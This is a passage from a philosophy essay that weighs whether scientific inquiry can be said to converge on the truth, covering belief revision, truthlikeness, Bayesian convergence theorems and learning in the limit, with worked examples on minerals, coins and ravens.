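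We therefore cannot measure a disturbance by counting the sentences we lose. Counting would fail anyway, because a theory closed under consequence contains infinitely many sentences.

Quine's interpreters disagree about how much of science he thought a failed prediction puts at risk. He wrote in 1951 that the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science, and later called this statement needlessly strong. Many readers think he had moderated his view, but Verhaegh argues in *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism* that he never changed his mind about the scope of his holism. The wider scope suits a limit of total theories, because if only one block of science were at risk at a time, the maxim would compare versions of that block rather than total theories.

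### Ranking revisions without numbers

Logicians who study belief revision have made "disturbs least" precise without a metric. In 1988 Adam Grove proposed surrounding a theory with nested sets of possible worlds, which he called spheres. The innermost sphere contains the worlds the theory allows, and the outermost contains all worlds. When we learn something that contradicts the theory, we find the smallest sphere that contains at least one world where the new information is true. The revised theory allows only the worlds in that sphere where the information is true.

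Suppose the mineralogists believe that the chemical law holds, that litholite has the guessed composition and that the sample was hot enough. These three beliefs can be true or false in eight combinations, which we can arrange as follows.

| Sphere | Worlds it adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | All three beliefs are true |
| 2 | Only the belief about composition is false |
| 3 | The law holds but the sample was not hot enough (two worlds) |
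| 4 | The law fails (four worlds) |

The missing gas shows that the three beliefs are not all true, which rules out the only world in sphere 1. Sphere 2 is the smallest sphere with a remaining world, so the mineralogists keep the law and the temperature reading and conclude that the composition is different. This reasoning uses only the order of the spheres, not a distance.

Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson described the same kind of revision by ranking beliefs instead of worlds. One belief is more entrenched than another if the nearest worlds where it is false are farther out than the nearest worlds where the other is false. In the example, the law is the most entrenched belief and the composition is the least.

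Entrenchment differs from Quine's centrality. "All swans are white" entails "this swan is white", so the general claim is false in every world where the specific one is false. The general claim can therefore never be the more entrenched of the two, although Quine puts general laws nearer the center. Logical truths hold in every world, so nobody can give them up, whereas Quine allowed that we might one day revise logic. Entrenchment measures only how strongly a belief resists revision, which is all we need to decide which revision disturbs a theory least.

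### Distance from the wrong theory

The revision that disturbs a theory least can move it away from the truth. Suppose the mineralogists guessed litholite's composition correctly and the sample was hot enough, but the chemical law has an exception. The original theory was then wrong only about the law, while the revised theory is wrong about both the law and the composition. If we also count the original theory's prediction of gas as a mistake, each theory has two. By either count, the revised theory has no fewer mistakes, even though the observation was correct and the mineralogists followed the maxim.

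When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept Newton's theory and proposed that there was another planet. Observers found the planet, Neptune, in 1846. Le Verrier tried the same approach with Mercury, whose orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, and proposed a planet called Vulcan. Vulcan does not exist, and explaining Mercury's orbit took general relativity, which replaced Newton's theory of gravity.

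Another problem is that the spheres change with each revision. Suppose a better chemical analysis now shows that litholite had the guessed composition after all. The mineralogists need spheres around their revised theory, but the old spheres do not determine the new ones. A rule called natural revision moves the newly accepted world to the center and leaves the others in their old order. The nearest world with the guessed composition is then the original one, so the mineralogists return to their first theory and have to deny that the gas was missing.

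Another rule, lexicographic revision, ranks every world compatible with the missing gas ahead of every world that is not. The mineralogists then conclude that the sample was not hot enough. The maxim does not determine which rule to use, because natural revision preserves more of the old order and lexicographic revision preserves more of the old evidence.

Showing that science's revisions keep getting smaller would not be enough to show that science is converging. If each revision has its own ordering, we have no common scale for comparing it with the last. Even for numbers, shrinking steps do not guarantee a limit. The sums 1, 1 + 1/2, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on grow without bound. And a person who ignores all contrary evidence, as in what Peirce called the method of tenacity, makes no revisions at all.

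### Spheres around the target

We could try to repair the proposal by centering the spheres on the target theory. Theory *A* would be nearer the target than theory *B* if someone who held the target theory would have to disturb it less to adopt *A* than to adopt *B*. This relation can hold even if we don't know the target, just as a sequence of numbers can have a limit that nobody has calculated.

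This version also allows an endless approach to the truth. In the language with infinitely many true atoms *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃, ..., suppose someone who knew the whole truth would be most reluctant to give up *p*₁, then *p*₂, and so on. The worlds that get the first *n* atoms right then form a sphere around the truth, which shrinks as *n* grows. The sequence whose *n*th theory is right about only the first *n* atoms eventually enters each sphere and stays there, while any rival to the truth lies outside some sphere. The sequence therefore tends to the truth, and we have used only "nearer than" to show this.

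The ranking matches that of the earlier metric, which is based on the first atom about which two theories disagree. Entrenchment now gives a reason to list the atoms in a particular order, but a theory that is wrong only about *p*₁ still counts as farther from the truth than one that is right only about *p*₁.

The repair also depends on what people at the end of inquiry would be reluctant to give up. Two communities could hold the same final theory but be more attached to different parts of it, and they would then rank earlier theories differently. Anyone who defines truth as the limit of inquiry faces the same circle as with genuine properties, because the ordering comes from the final theory. A realist can avoid this circle, but must explain why reluctance to give up a belief is related to nearness to the truth.

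Quine's later work makes that explanation harder to defend. Carlson notes that in 1950 Quine described a theory as implying its predictions, but by 1982 he wrote of associations between sentences, so that a failed prediction seems to lead people to cut the weaker associations. If entrenchment is only the strength of a habit, it is a fact about people. Carlson argues that Quine can still recognize that some beliefs support others. This gives the realist a better answer, since a mistake about a belief that supports many others may make more of the theory wrong.

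### Comparing what theories predict

Quine's account of testing suggests a different definition, which compares theories by the observation categoricals they imply. An observation categorical is his term for a sentence of the form "Whenever this, that" in which both parts are observation sentences. One of his examples is "When a willow grows at the water's edge, it leans over the water." A hypothesis implies such sentences only with the help of accepted theory, so holism does not prevent comparing whole theories this way.

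We could apply Popper's definition to categoricals alone, comparing the true and false ones each theory implies, but we would still face a version of his problem. Suppose *A* correctly predicts that willows lean over the water and wrongly predicts that hot litholite gives off gas, while *B* makes only the wrong prediction. *A* ought then to be nearer the truth than *B*.

But Quine lets us join observation sentences with "and". *A* therefore also implies that whenever a willow grows at the water's edge and litholite is heated above 180°C, the willow leans over the water and gas escapes. Once someone heats litholite beside a willow, this is another false categorical, and *B* does not imply it, so the definition does not rank *A* above *B*.

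We could exclude compound predictions, much as Schurz and Weingartner excluded irrelevant consequences, but we would need a list of simple ones. We might count an observation sentence as simple if people learn it directly, by hearing others use it in the right circumstances. But Quine says that different people learn different sentences this way.

Even a successful definition of this kind would leave theories tied if they made the same predictions. Ishida, who thinks Peirce can allow convergence to several elements, might accept several limits here. But a tie between theories that disagree about what exists would not satisfy Peirce, who wanted us to learn what is real from the final opinion.

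### Consensus

Raïd and Belabas think Quine was mainly asking what it could mean at all to call one theory nearer to a limit than another. They do not think he was demanding a formal definition of convergence, which would have been excessive. Several of Peirce's defenders answer by pointing to what investigators do, but Robert Almeder appeals to the probability of a proposition.

Cheryl Misak concedes to Quine that inquiry can go very wrong for generations, so a given stage of inquiry need not belong to a convergent process. She claims that Peirce needs only consensus. She concedes more than she needs to, since a sequence can converge despite long setbacks, but if consensus is simply agreement, she can do without "nearer than". Legg objects that her reading overrides passages in which Peirce clearly wrote about approximation, and Liszka objects that consensus can itself be a convergence towards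 a limit.

A more serious problem is that people can agree for bad reasons. Reynolds (2000), in *Statistical Method and the Peircean Account of Truth*, distinguishes convergence of a series of values from a merger of opinion among people. If the share of heads in repeated coin tosses settles near one half, that may give everyone a reason to agree about the coin. But a group could agree without any tosses. According to Reynolds, Peirce held that only the scientific method makes agreement depend on convergence in the evidence. Misak can do without a distance between theories, but for questions such as the coin's bias she still needs the measurements to converge.

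Stable agreement is also too easy to get if it is all we want. As Reynolds notes, we could get it by believing only tautologies. Peirce wanted beliefs to give us "a maximum of expectation and a minimum of surprise", so they must also help us predict what will happen.

Christopher Hookway's version, which Liszka quotes, improves on bare consensus. On his view, if a statement is true, anyone who investigated it long enough and well enough would eventually come to believe it and go on believing it. His version requires good methods. It needs no distance between theories because it concerns one question at a time, but it also gives us no way to say that today's theory is nearer the truth than yesterday's.

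### A vague relation

Peter Skagestad concedes to Quine only that the idea of approaching the truth is vague. He sees the vagueness as an advantage, because the idea can be useful in young sciences and gain a quantitative meaning in mature ones. For example, physicists measuring the speed of light can choose any margin of error. By taking enough measurements, they can bring the probability that their result falls within that margin as close to 1 as they like.

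In 100 tosses of a fair coin, for example, there is a better than 95 percent chance that the share of heads will be within 0.1 of one half. In 10,000 tosses, there is a similar chance that it will be within 0.01. Reynolds points out that under the law of large numbers the probability of convergence is 1, which does not strictly guarantee convergence in a particular series. This is a small reservation, and Skagestad's account fits Peirce's own example of the speed of light well.

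Converging measurements do not answer Quine's objection, because they approach a number and not a theory. Physicists already have a theory that defines the quantity they are measuring. If a later theory replaces that quantity, we cannot use a larger sample to determine which theory is nearer the truth.

Vagueness also causes more trouble for limits than for ordinary comparisons. We may be able to say that Newton's physics is nearer the truth than Aristotle's without precisely defining "nearer than", just as we can say that one man is balder than another without counting hairs. But a limit defined by "nearer than" also requires comparisons with rivals as close to the target as we like, and a vague relation is least likely to settle those.

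### New predictions

Legg agrees that we have no practical way to measure a theory's absolute distance from the truth, but she thinks scientists regularly judge whether one theory is nearer than another. Suppose two theories are identical except that one has an extra hypothesis that successfully predicts something the other does not. Legg counts the theory with the extra hypothesis as nearer the truth. The comparison is then meaningful by Peirce's own standard, because it tells us what to expect from the two theories.

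The new hypothesis may also make false predictions. Legg follows Peirce in rejecting the requirement that it make more true predictions than false ones, because "predictions are not units". Suppose someone predicts a total eclipse at noon on Tuesday, and the eclipse occurs then but is only partial. We can count one false prediction, or two true ones (the day and the time) and one false one (the type of eclipse).

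Legg instead gives priority to new successes. Her example is Copernicus's hypothesis that the earth goes around the sun. By the science of the day, many of its predictions were false, including that Mercury and Venus should change noticeably in apparent size during the year. Astronomers increasingly accepted it anyway because its true predictions were so new and suggestive, and Galileo and Kepler later dealt with the false ones. Telescopes showed that Venus does change in apparent size. This supports Legg's advice to be patient with a promising hypothesis, since an apparent failure may turn out to be a success.

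However, her rule is too generous as a definition. If we add to any theory the guess that each of the next hundred coin tosses will land heads, about half of these new predictions will probably be right. If the false ones don't count against the theory, we have brought it nearer the truth by guessing. Guessing tails every time would work just as well. Copernicus replaced part of the older astronomy rather than just adding to it, so we would have to extend the rule to rival theories to cover his case. But then the theory that predicts heads and the theory that predicts tails would each be nearer the truth than the other.

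Legg could answer that she does not mean lucky guesses. She says that scientists who make genuinely new true predictions obviously understand something better than before. That is plausible for Copernicus, but we would then need an account of understanding to distinguish him from the person guessing coin tosses.

Legg also holds that we cannot go on diverging from the truth forever while our predictive power keeps increasing. But theories can keep improving without ever correcting a particular mistake, as in the earlier sequence that always denies *p*₁. If *p*₁ reports the result of an experiment, someone can expose the mistake by performing it, but if no observation bears on *p*₁, the mistake can survive any increase in predictive power.

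## Can probability define convergence on the truth?

Quine's "nearer than" is easy to define for probabilities, because they are numbers. Bayesians treat an investigator's degrees of belief in hypotheses as probabilities that change with the evidence. We can then ask whether her probability for a true hypothesis approaches 1, without measuring the distance between any two theories.

Several theorems show that a Bayesian should expect her beliefs to converge on the truth. But they apply only if the truth is among the possibilities she considers and the evidence can distinguish it from the others. Otherwise her beliefs may converge on a false hypothesis, or not converge at all.

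### Probability in Peirce

Almeder answers Quine by reading Peirce as claiming that the probability of a proposition approaches a limit. A probability can approach 1 forever without reaching it, which fits one of the thirteen theories of truth that Almeder found in Peirce in 1985. In Jon Alan Schmidt's summary of them, which Downard (2017) quotes in *Truth as Regulative or Real; Continuity and Boscovich points*, this is the view that truth is an ideal limit that science approaches asymptotically but never reaches.

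But Peirce took probabilities to be frequencies. A coin's probability of heads is the share of tosses in which it lands heads. For a hypothesis about the speed of light to have a probability, it would have to be true in some share of universes, and Peirce wrote that we could speak of such a share only if universes were "as plenty as blackberries". Liszka calls him an avowed anti-Bayesian and cites 2.748, where Peirce denied that his theory assigns any probability to the conclusion of an induction and said it gives only the frequency with which that kind of induction leads us right.

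The dissertation *Peirce's Conceptions of Truth* instead reads Peirce as thinking that only the long run could determine whether scientific statements are true, and that for now we can ascertain only their probability. But 2.748 is hard to explain away, so Almeder's proposal works better as a repair of Peirce's theory than as an account of what he meant.

### Truth as a limit of probabilities

In *Probabilist Antirealism*, Douven, Horsten and Romeijn (2010) turn the repair into a formal definition of truth. Antirealists hold that truth is conceptually tied to what people can find out. According to the paper, they had until then offered only sketches of a theory of truth.

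They start with evidence sentences, such as "There is a chair in my study". An evidence sentence is true if any rational inquirer would be certain of it in circumstances good enough for checking it. For the chair, that means looking around the study with the lights on and a clear head.

Other sentences are theoretical. Let *A*ₜ be the conjunction of all the evidence that the community has accepted by stage *t*. For a theoretical sentence φ without words like "and" or "all", the definition is:

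φ is true if and only if, for every inquirer *i*, Prᵢ(φ | *A*ₜ) → 1 as *t* → ∞.

The sentence is false if every inquirer's probability tends to 0, and indeterminate in all other cases. The inquirers must obey the laws of probability and start out certain only of logical truths. They must also update by Bayes's rule, so their probability for φ after learning some evidence is their old probability for φ given that evidence.

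This definition gives a precise sense in which opinion approaches a limit, for each sentence separately. It also deals with Quine's worry about ties, because a sentence on which inquirers never agree has no truth value. But that could leave much of science without truth values, and Douven and colleagues admit that their conditions on rationality are too weak to show how many theoretical sentences have them. They also fix the language at the outset, so the definition doesn't help with theories that introduce new vocabulary.

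Truth can also depend on the order in which the community accepts its evidence. Douven and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, since an antirealist should expect truth to depend on whatever the final opinion depends on. Peirce would probably have objected, since he wrote that investigation carries people "by a force outside of themselves to one and the same conclusion". The definition also requires only that the evidence keep growing, so a community that recorded nothing but rainfall forever would satisfy it.

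An example by the philosopher Timothy Williamson shows that laws are another problem. Suppose an inquirer has seen *t* objects, all with property *F*, and gives the next one a 2/(*t* + 3) chance of having *F*. That is 2/3 for the first object, 1/2 for the second, and 2 percent after 97 objects, so the more *F*s she sees, the less she expects another. If every object has *F*, her probability for each instance reaches 1 once she has seen it. But her probability for "everything has *F*" is never more than 2/(*t* + 3), so it tends to 0. Williamson adds a second property to the example so that every consistent sentence, including the law, starts with a positive probability.

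We could say that a general sentence is true when all its instances are. "Everything has *F*" is then true, although the inquirers become ever more certain that it is false. If we instead apply the limit definition to general sentences too, every instance is true but the general sentence is false, as happened earlier with the electrically neutral objects. Douven and colleagues think an antirealist could accept this, and hope that stricter standards of rationality might exclude such inquirers.

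### What the theorems guarantee

Three theorems describe when beliefs converge. All assume countable additivity, which means that if no two events in an infinite sequence *E*₁, *E*₂, *E*₃, … can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities.

| Theorem | Further conditions | What converges | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doob (1953) | The hypothesis concerns only the sequence of observations | One person's probability for the hypothesis, to 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false | The difference between two numbers |
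| Gaifman and Snir (1982) | Evidence sentences separate the models of the language | One person's probability for each sentence, to 1 or 0 in the same way | The difference between two numbers |
| Blackwell and Dubins (1962) | Two people agree about which events have probability 0 | Their probabilities, to each other | The largest difference over all events |

Huttegger (2022), in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, explains Doob's theorem using an infinite sequence of coin tosses. The theorem applies to martingales, which are sequences that stay constant on average, such as a Bayesian's probabilities. Suppose she thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. She expects heads with probability 3/4, which would raise her probability for "two-headed" to 2/3, and tails with probability 1/4, which would lower it to 0. The average is 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, her present probability.

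This limits how often she can expect to change her mind. Imagine a gambler who buys a one-dollar bet on the hypothesis whenever her probability falls below 0.4 and sells it when her probability rises above 0.6. Each completed swing earns him at least 20 cents, and he can lose at most 40 cents on a bet he hasn't yet sold. But she regards every price as fair, so she expects his profit to be zero. The expected number of completed swings therefore can't exceed two, and she must give endless swings a probability of 0. The same argument works for any other pair of thresholds, so she expects her probability to converge.

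Gaifman and Snir's theorem covers sentences of a first-order language. Its main condition is that any two models of the language differ over some evidence sentence, apart from a set of models with probability 0. This rules out rival theories that no evidence could separate. If every possible observation is as probable under one theory as under the other, no evidence changes the ratio of their probabilities.

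The distance in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, total variation, is a metric on probability functions. It is the largest difference between the probabilities two people assign to any event, so if their total variation distance is 0.01, they differ by at most 0.01 on every question about the observations. The convergence is therefore uniform across events, although how soon they get that close depends on what they observe.

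These theorems show only that the exceptions to convergence have probability 0 according to a person's own degrees of belief, so none of them guarantees convergence in every case. Peirce wanted more when he wrote that induction "must" converge to the truth. *Convergence to the Truth* (2024) interprets his "must" as a guarantee of convergence in every possible world compatible with what the inquirer does not doubt.

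### Two people and a coin

Suppose one person starts out thinking that every possible bias of a coin is equally likely, a prior that statisticians call Beta(1,1). Another strongly expects heads and has the prior Beta(9,1). With a Beta(*a*,*b*) prior, the estimated chance of heads on the next toss is

(*a* + number of heads) ÷ (*a* + *b* + number of tosses).

If 60 percent of the tosses land heads, their estimates are as follows.

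| Tosses | Estimate from Beta(1,1) | Estimate from Beta(9,1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.583 | 0.75 | 0.167 |
| 100 | 0.598 | 0.627 | 0.029 |
| 1,000 | 0.600 | 0.603 | 0.003 |

They disagree more about some other claims. After 1,000 tosses, the first person gives a probability of about 0.50 that more than 60 percent of tosses will land heads in the long run, and the second gives about 0.58. Total variation reflects this larger disagreement, and it also tends to 0, but more slowly.

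Both people started by giving some probability to every range of biases. Someone who was certain from the start that the coin was fair would still estimate 0.5 after a million tosses, however many landed heads.

### Belot's charge of immodesty

The philosopher Gordon Belot thinks Doob's theorem makes Bayesians too sure of themselves. No finite run of tosses can establish or refute the hypothesis that from some toss on, a coin always lands the same way. Yet the theorem requires a Bayesian to be certain her probability for the hypothesis will converge to the right value.

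Some sequences of tosses would keep her from converging on the truth. In one, the coin lands heads until her probability for the hypothesis rises above 0.9, then gives a mixture of heads and tails until her probability falls below 0.1, then heads again, and so on forever. The hypothesis is false, but her probability keeps climbing back above 0.9. Belot assumes that she is open-minded, roughly in the sense that no finite run of tosses settles her opinion for good. He then proves that the sequences on which she fails form a "comeager" set, which is large in one topological sense, even though she gives that set a probability of 0.

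The topological part of the argument is weak, because it would count against almost any expectation about the long run. The sequences in which the share of heads never converges also form a comeager set, yet few people would call it immodest to expect a fair coin's share of heads to converge to one half. Jessi Cisewski and colleagues argue that topological size is irrelevant to probability. But as Huttegger says, it still seems troubling that a Bayesian must be certain of learning the truth about hypotheses that finite evidence may never bear on.

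Adam Elga replies that Bayesians can reject countable additivity. Suppose someone thinks that a coin is either fair forever or fair up to some toss and then always lands heads, and gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. She gives probability 0 to the change happening at any particular toss. Countable additivity forbids this, because infinitely many zeros add up to 0, not 1/2. Without it, her beliefs are allowed, and any finite run of tosses is equally probable on both hypotheses. She therefore knows that her probability for each hypothesis will stay at 1/2 forever.

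Elga's reply clears Bayesians of the charge, but it takes away the general guarantee that made their approach attractive to a follower of Peirce.

Huttegger keeps countable additivity. In *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015), he argued that the worry largely disappears if we think of convergence as learning from a large but finite number of observations. His later article develops this idea with nonstandard numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small numbers that obey many of the ordinary laws of arithmetic. He imagines tossing a fair coin an infinitely large number of times and considers the hypothesis that the last toss lands heads. A Bayesian's probability for this hypothesis stays at 1/2 at every finite stage and jumps to 0 or 1 only at the last toss.

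Ordinary probability theory has no simple way to distinguish this kind of hypothesis from one that finite evidence can approximate. In Huttegger's framework, a Bayesian can be practically certain that her opinion will not fluctuate forever, but she expects it to approach the truth only if she thinks she would learn nothing substantially new from infinitely late observations. She might think this about the claim that the long-run share of heads is one half, but not about a claim about the last toss.

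This seems about the right amount of modesty for a single inquirer. It is less helpful for defining truth as a limit, because that definition requires beliefs to actually converge, not just an inquirer to be confident that they will.

### Hypotheses nobody has thought of

Einstein's general relativity was not on anyone's list of hypotheses in 1850. On the standard Bayesian account, a hypothesis missing from the list has probability 0, and no evidence can raise it. No list is long enough to avoid this problem. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) note in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* that a Bayesian can't include every possible truth from the start, even in theory.

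Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn therefore proposed an "open-minded" Bayesianism that allows new hypotheses to be added later. In one version, a person gives the new hypothesis whatever probability *p* she likes and multiplies the probabilities of the others by 1 − *p*. If two hypotheses have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the new one gets 0.5, the old ones fall to 0.4 and 0.1.

Sterkenburg and de Heide ask whether such a person will converge on the truth once someone has proposed it. They prove that none of Wenmackers and Romeijn's versions guarantees this, even if we require only that her predictions approach those of the true hypothesis.

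An endless supply of false hypotheses that fit the past too well can keep predictions from converging on the truth. Suppose a coin is fair and "the coin is fair" is already among the hypotheses. Before each toss, someone proposes that the coin was bound to land exactly as it has so far and will land heads from now on. If each proposal gets a probability of 1/2 when it is made, the predicted chance of heads is always at least 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. Each tails refutes all the proposals so far, but someone makes a new one before the next toss, so the prediction never gets close to 1/2.

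Sterkenburg and de Heide's own version is "forward-looking". It limits the total probability available to new theories and gives them no credit for fitting data that people already had. In the coin example, if successive proposals were given probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, their influence would fade and the prediction would approach 1/2. With these restrictions, they recover a form of the guarantee.

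This is a serious drawback, because scientists often give a new theory credit for explaining old data. For example, general relativity explained what astronomers already knew about Mercury's orbit, and physicists counted this strongly in its favor. The guarantee also applies only once someone proposes the true hypothesis, which may never happen.

### When every hypothesis is false

Suppose a coin is fair, but the only hypotheses considered are that its chance of heads is 0.3 and that it is 0.6. If 50 of 100 tosses land heads, that result is about 794 times as probable if the chance is 0.6 as if it is 0.3. Someone who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally probable is now more than 99.8 percent sure that the chance is 0.6, which is false.

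The quantity that decides between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the true chance of heads is *p* and a hypothesis gives it as *q*, the divergence is

*D*(*p*, *q*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

A hypothesis's divergence from the truth is the average amount per toss by which the logarithm of the probability given by the truth exceeds the logarithm of the probability given by the hypothesis. For the fair coin, the divergence is 0.087 for the hypothesis 0.3 and 0.020 for 0.6. The logarithm of the odds in favor of 0.6 over 0.3 therefore grows by an average of 0.067 per toss, so the odds grow exponentially. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk proved that, under fairly general conditions, belief concentrates on whichever hypotheses have the least divergence from the truth.

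Divergence therefore ranks false hypotheses by nearness to the truth, and evidence leads a Bayesian to the nearest one on her list. But divergence is not a metric, because it is not symmetric and it violates the triangle inequality. *D*(0.5, 0.3) is 0.087, while *D*(0.3, 0.5) is 0.082. Going from 0.5 to 0.3 by way of 0.4 gives 0.020 + 0.023 = 0.043, about half of the 0.087 for going directly. These failures don't matter if we only want a ranking.

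The ranking can differ from the one subtraction gives. If a coin lands heads one time in ten, the hypothesis that it never lands heads is off by 0.1, and the hypothesis that it lands heads three times in ten is off by 0.2. But the divergence is infinite for the first hypothesis, because a single heads refutes it, and only 0.116 for the second.

If two hypotheses are equally near the truth, belief may not converge. Suppose the list for the fair coin contains only 0.4 and 0.6. When heads are 12 ahead of tails, the odds are about 130 to 1 in favor of 0.6, and when tails are 12 ahead, 0.4 is favored by the same odds. With probability 1, a fair coin will keep returning to both situations, so the person will alternate forever between being nearly certain of 0.6 and nearly certain of 0.4. Quine expected countless theories to tie for first place, but here a tie between two is enough to prevent a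 limit.

Miller's translations can't reverse a ranking by divergence, because they redescribe the possible outcomes without changing the probability each theory gives them. But divergence doesn't rank his two weather theories. If the weather is certain to be hot, rainy and windy, a theory's divergence depends only on the probability it gives to that combination. "Cold, rainy and windy" and "cold, dry and still" both give it probability 0, so both are infinitely far from the truth.

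### Probability and truthlikeness

A hypothesis can be near the truth and have no chance of being true. Vignero and Wenmackers (2021), in *Degrees of riskiness, falsifiability, and truthlikeness*, discuss an example in which one stock market pundit predicts that an index will end the year between 990 and 1,010, and another predicts between 900 and 1,100. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 1,011 and 1,021, and the index ends at 1,015.

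The narrow prediction is now refuted, so the wide one gets all the probability. Yet the narrow one missed by only five points and was nearly as precise as the truth. We might well want to hear more from the pundit who made it, but Vignero and Wenmackers point out that probabilities alone can't justify this interest. Divergence doesn't help, because it is infinite for the narrow prediction and about 3 for the wide one. To call the narrow prediction a near miss, we need a measure of how similar the predictions are to the truth in position and shape.

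Counting correct answers won't show which theory is closer to the truth. In another of their examples, three outcomes have true probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. One theory gives 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, and another gives 0.18, 0.51 and 0.31. The first theory gets one number right and the second gets none, but the second is clearly closer. Here divergence ranks them sensibly, at 0.55 for the first theory and 0.001 for the second.

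Niiniluoto combines probability with truthlikeness. Since we don't know the truth, we can't calculate how near a theory is to it, but we can calculate how near the theory is to each possible answer. The theory's expected truthlikeness is the average of these values, weighted by how probable each answer is on our evidence.

Suppose a jar contains 40 coins with probability 0.4, 59 with probability 0.3, or 61 with probability 0.3. The table gives several guesses' expected distance from the truth, so lower numbers mean greater expected truthlikeness.

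| Guess | Probability | Expected distance, by subtraction | Expected distance, if every wrong guess is at distance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.4 | 12 | 0.6 |
| 59 | 0.3 | 8.2 | 0.7 |
| 60 | 0 | 8.6 | 1 |
| 61 | 0.3 | 9 | 0.7 |

If we measure distance by subtraction, "60" is a better guess than "40", although "60" is certainly false and "40" is the most probable. If every wrong guess is equally far from the truth, a guess's expected distance is 1 minus its probability, so "40" is the best guess.

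Expected truthlikeness therefore requires a distance, and the probabilities don't determine which one to use. We can use it to estimate how near a theory is to the truth only after we have defined "near", so it doesn't answer Quine. The estimate also depends on which hypotheses were considered. The person who considered only 0.3 and 0.6 for the fair coin became almost certain of 0.6, so she would estimate that 0.5 is about 0.1 away from the truth, even though 0.5 is the true value.

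## Can inquiry reach the truth without its theories getting steadily nearer?

For many questions, an inquirer can reach the right answer and keep it from then on, even if her earlier answers showed no trend towards it. This kind of convergence doesn't require a measure of distance between answers, because each answer is either right or wrong. For some questions, though, no method is sure to settle on the truth.

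Liszka replies to Quine that for Peirce, the method of induction, not the theories it tests, approximates to the truth. He cites passages such as 2.269, where Peirce claimed that people who persist in induction will eventually get the truth, "or an indefinite approximation to the truth, in regard to every question". On this reading, it would not count against Peirce if inductive tests led scientists to reject a whole line of theories.

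Liszka thinks the law of large numbers guarantees that induction succeeds. It does so for what Peirce called quantitative induction, which estimates a proportion from a sample. But Peirce also recognized crude induction, in which we accept a general claim, such as that the earth will go on turning once a day, because nothing has yet refuted it. Crude induction doesn't estimate a proportion, so it needs a different guarantee.

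In 7.215, Peirce imagined an ancient Greek who saw the tide rise every half-day and accepted that it always would. Peirce wrote that the Greek's only justification was that his method "must eventually correct any error that it leads us into".

### Settling on an answer

In 1938 Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, gave a similar defense of estimating a long-run frequency by the frequency observed so far. If the frequency has a limit, these estimates will approach it, and if it has no limit, no method could find one. This defense still relied on the distance between numbers.

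In a 1965 paper on computability, Hilary Putnam described a way to converge on an answer without measuring distance. He let a machine change its answer to a yes-or-no question, as long as it eventually settled on one. Suppose we want to know whether a computer program will ever halt. A machine can answer "no" while the program is running and change to "yes" if it halts. Its last answer is always right, but someone who has watched a program run for a year doesn't know whether "no" is the last answer.

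E. Mark Gold developed the same idea and in 1967 applied it to language learning. A learner hears sentences and guesses a grammar after each one. She identifies the language in the limit if, from some point on, she always guesses the same correct grammar. Her earlier guesses need not resemble it. In *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996), Kelly extended the approach to empirical questions and put it in topological terms.

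### The raven problem

The philosopher Hanti Lin gives an example in *Convergence to the Truth*. An inquirer observes ravens one at a time and wants to know whether all ravens are black. She assumes that if some are not, she would eventually see one by continuing to look. After each raven, she answers "yes" or "no" or suspends judgment.

Her method converges uniformly if there is some number *n* such that, in every world compatible with her assumption, her answer is right after *n* or more observations. No method can do this. Suppose *n* were 1,000. After 1,000 black ravens, her evidence is the same in the world where all ravens are black and in a world where the next one is white, so she gives the same answer in both and is wrong in one. The same argument works for any *n*.

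Her method converges pointwise if every world has such an *n*, which may differ from world to world. (For sequences of theories, the stage could differ from question to question, but here there is only one question.) Ordinary induction converges pointwise. The inquirer answers "yes" until she sees a raven that isn't black, and "no" after that. If all ravens are black, she is right from the start, and if the 500th is the first exception, she is right from then on.

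But some strange methods converge pointwise too. Counterinduction means concluding from a run of black ravens that not all ravens are black. An inquirer could do this once, after the tenth raven, and otherwise use ordinary induction. To exclude such methods, Lin also requires stability, which means that once the inquirer has the right answer, she never gives it up.

All the inquirers in this table answer "no" for good once they see an exception. They differ in what they answer before that.

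| Answer while every raven so far is black | Pointwise convergence? | Stability? |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | Yes | Yes |
| "Yes", except for "no" after the tenth raven | Yes | No |
| No answer for the first 1,000 ravens, then "yes" | Yes | Yes |
| Always "no" | No | Yes |

An inquirer who meets both standards can never use counterinduction. Suppose she has seen only black ravens and answers "no" after the tenth. If all ravens are black, pointwise convergence requires her to switch to "yes" eventually, say after the fiftieth. If instead the first fifty ravens are black and the next is white, she has the same evidence through the fiftieth, so she makes the same switch. Her method is unstable because in that case she gave up "no" when it was the right answer.

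### Carnap's complaint

In 1945 Rudolf Carnap objected that Reichenbach's defense of induction gives no guidance about the short run, which is what we care about. Someone could estimate the frequency of heads as 0 until the millionth toss, then switch to the observed frequency, and her estimates would still have the same limit as Reichenbach's.

Lin replies by developing a strategy that he traces to Putnam. He argues that we should require the highest standard achievable for the question at hand, and accept pointwise convergence alone only when nothing stronger is achievable. In the raven problem, the highest achievable standard is pointwise convergence with stability, which forbids counterinduction at every stage, including the present one.

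Lin (2024), in *Scientific Realism vs. Anti-Realism*, derives a version of Ockham's razor in the same way. An inquirer wants to know whether some quantity is exactly 0, and her evidence is a series of shrinking intervals that contain its true value. As long as the interval contains 0, she must not answer that the quantity differs from 0, even if the interval runs from −0.001 to 5.

This only partly answers Carnap, because the rule can forbid an answer but never requires one. An inquirer who suspends judgment for the first million ravens meets both standards. Showing that she should already have concluded that all ravens are black would require a further standard, such as one against needless delay.

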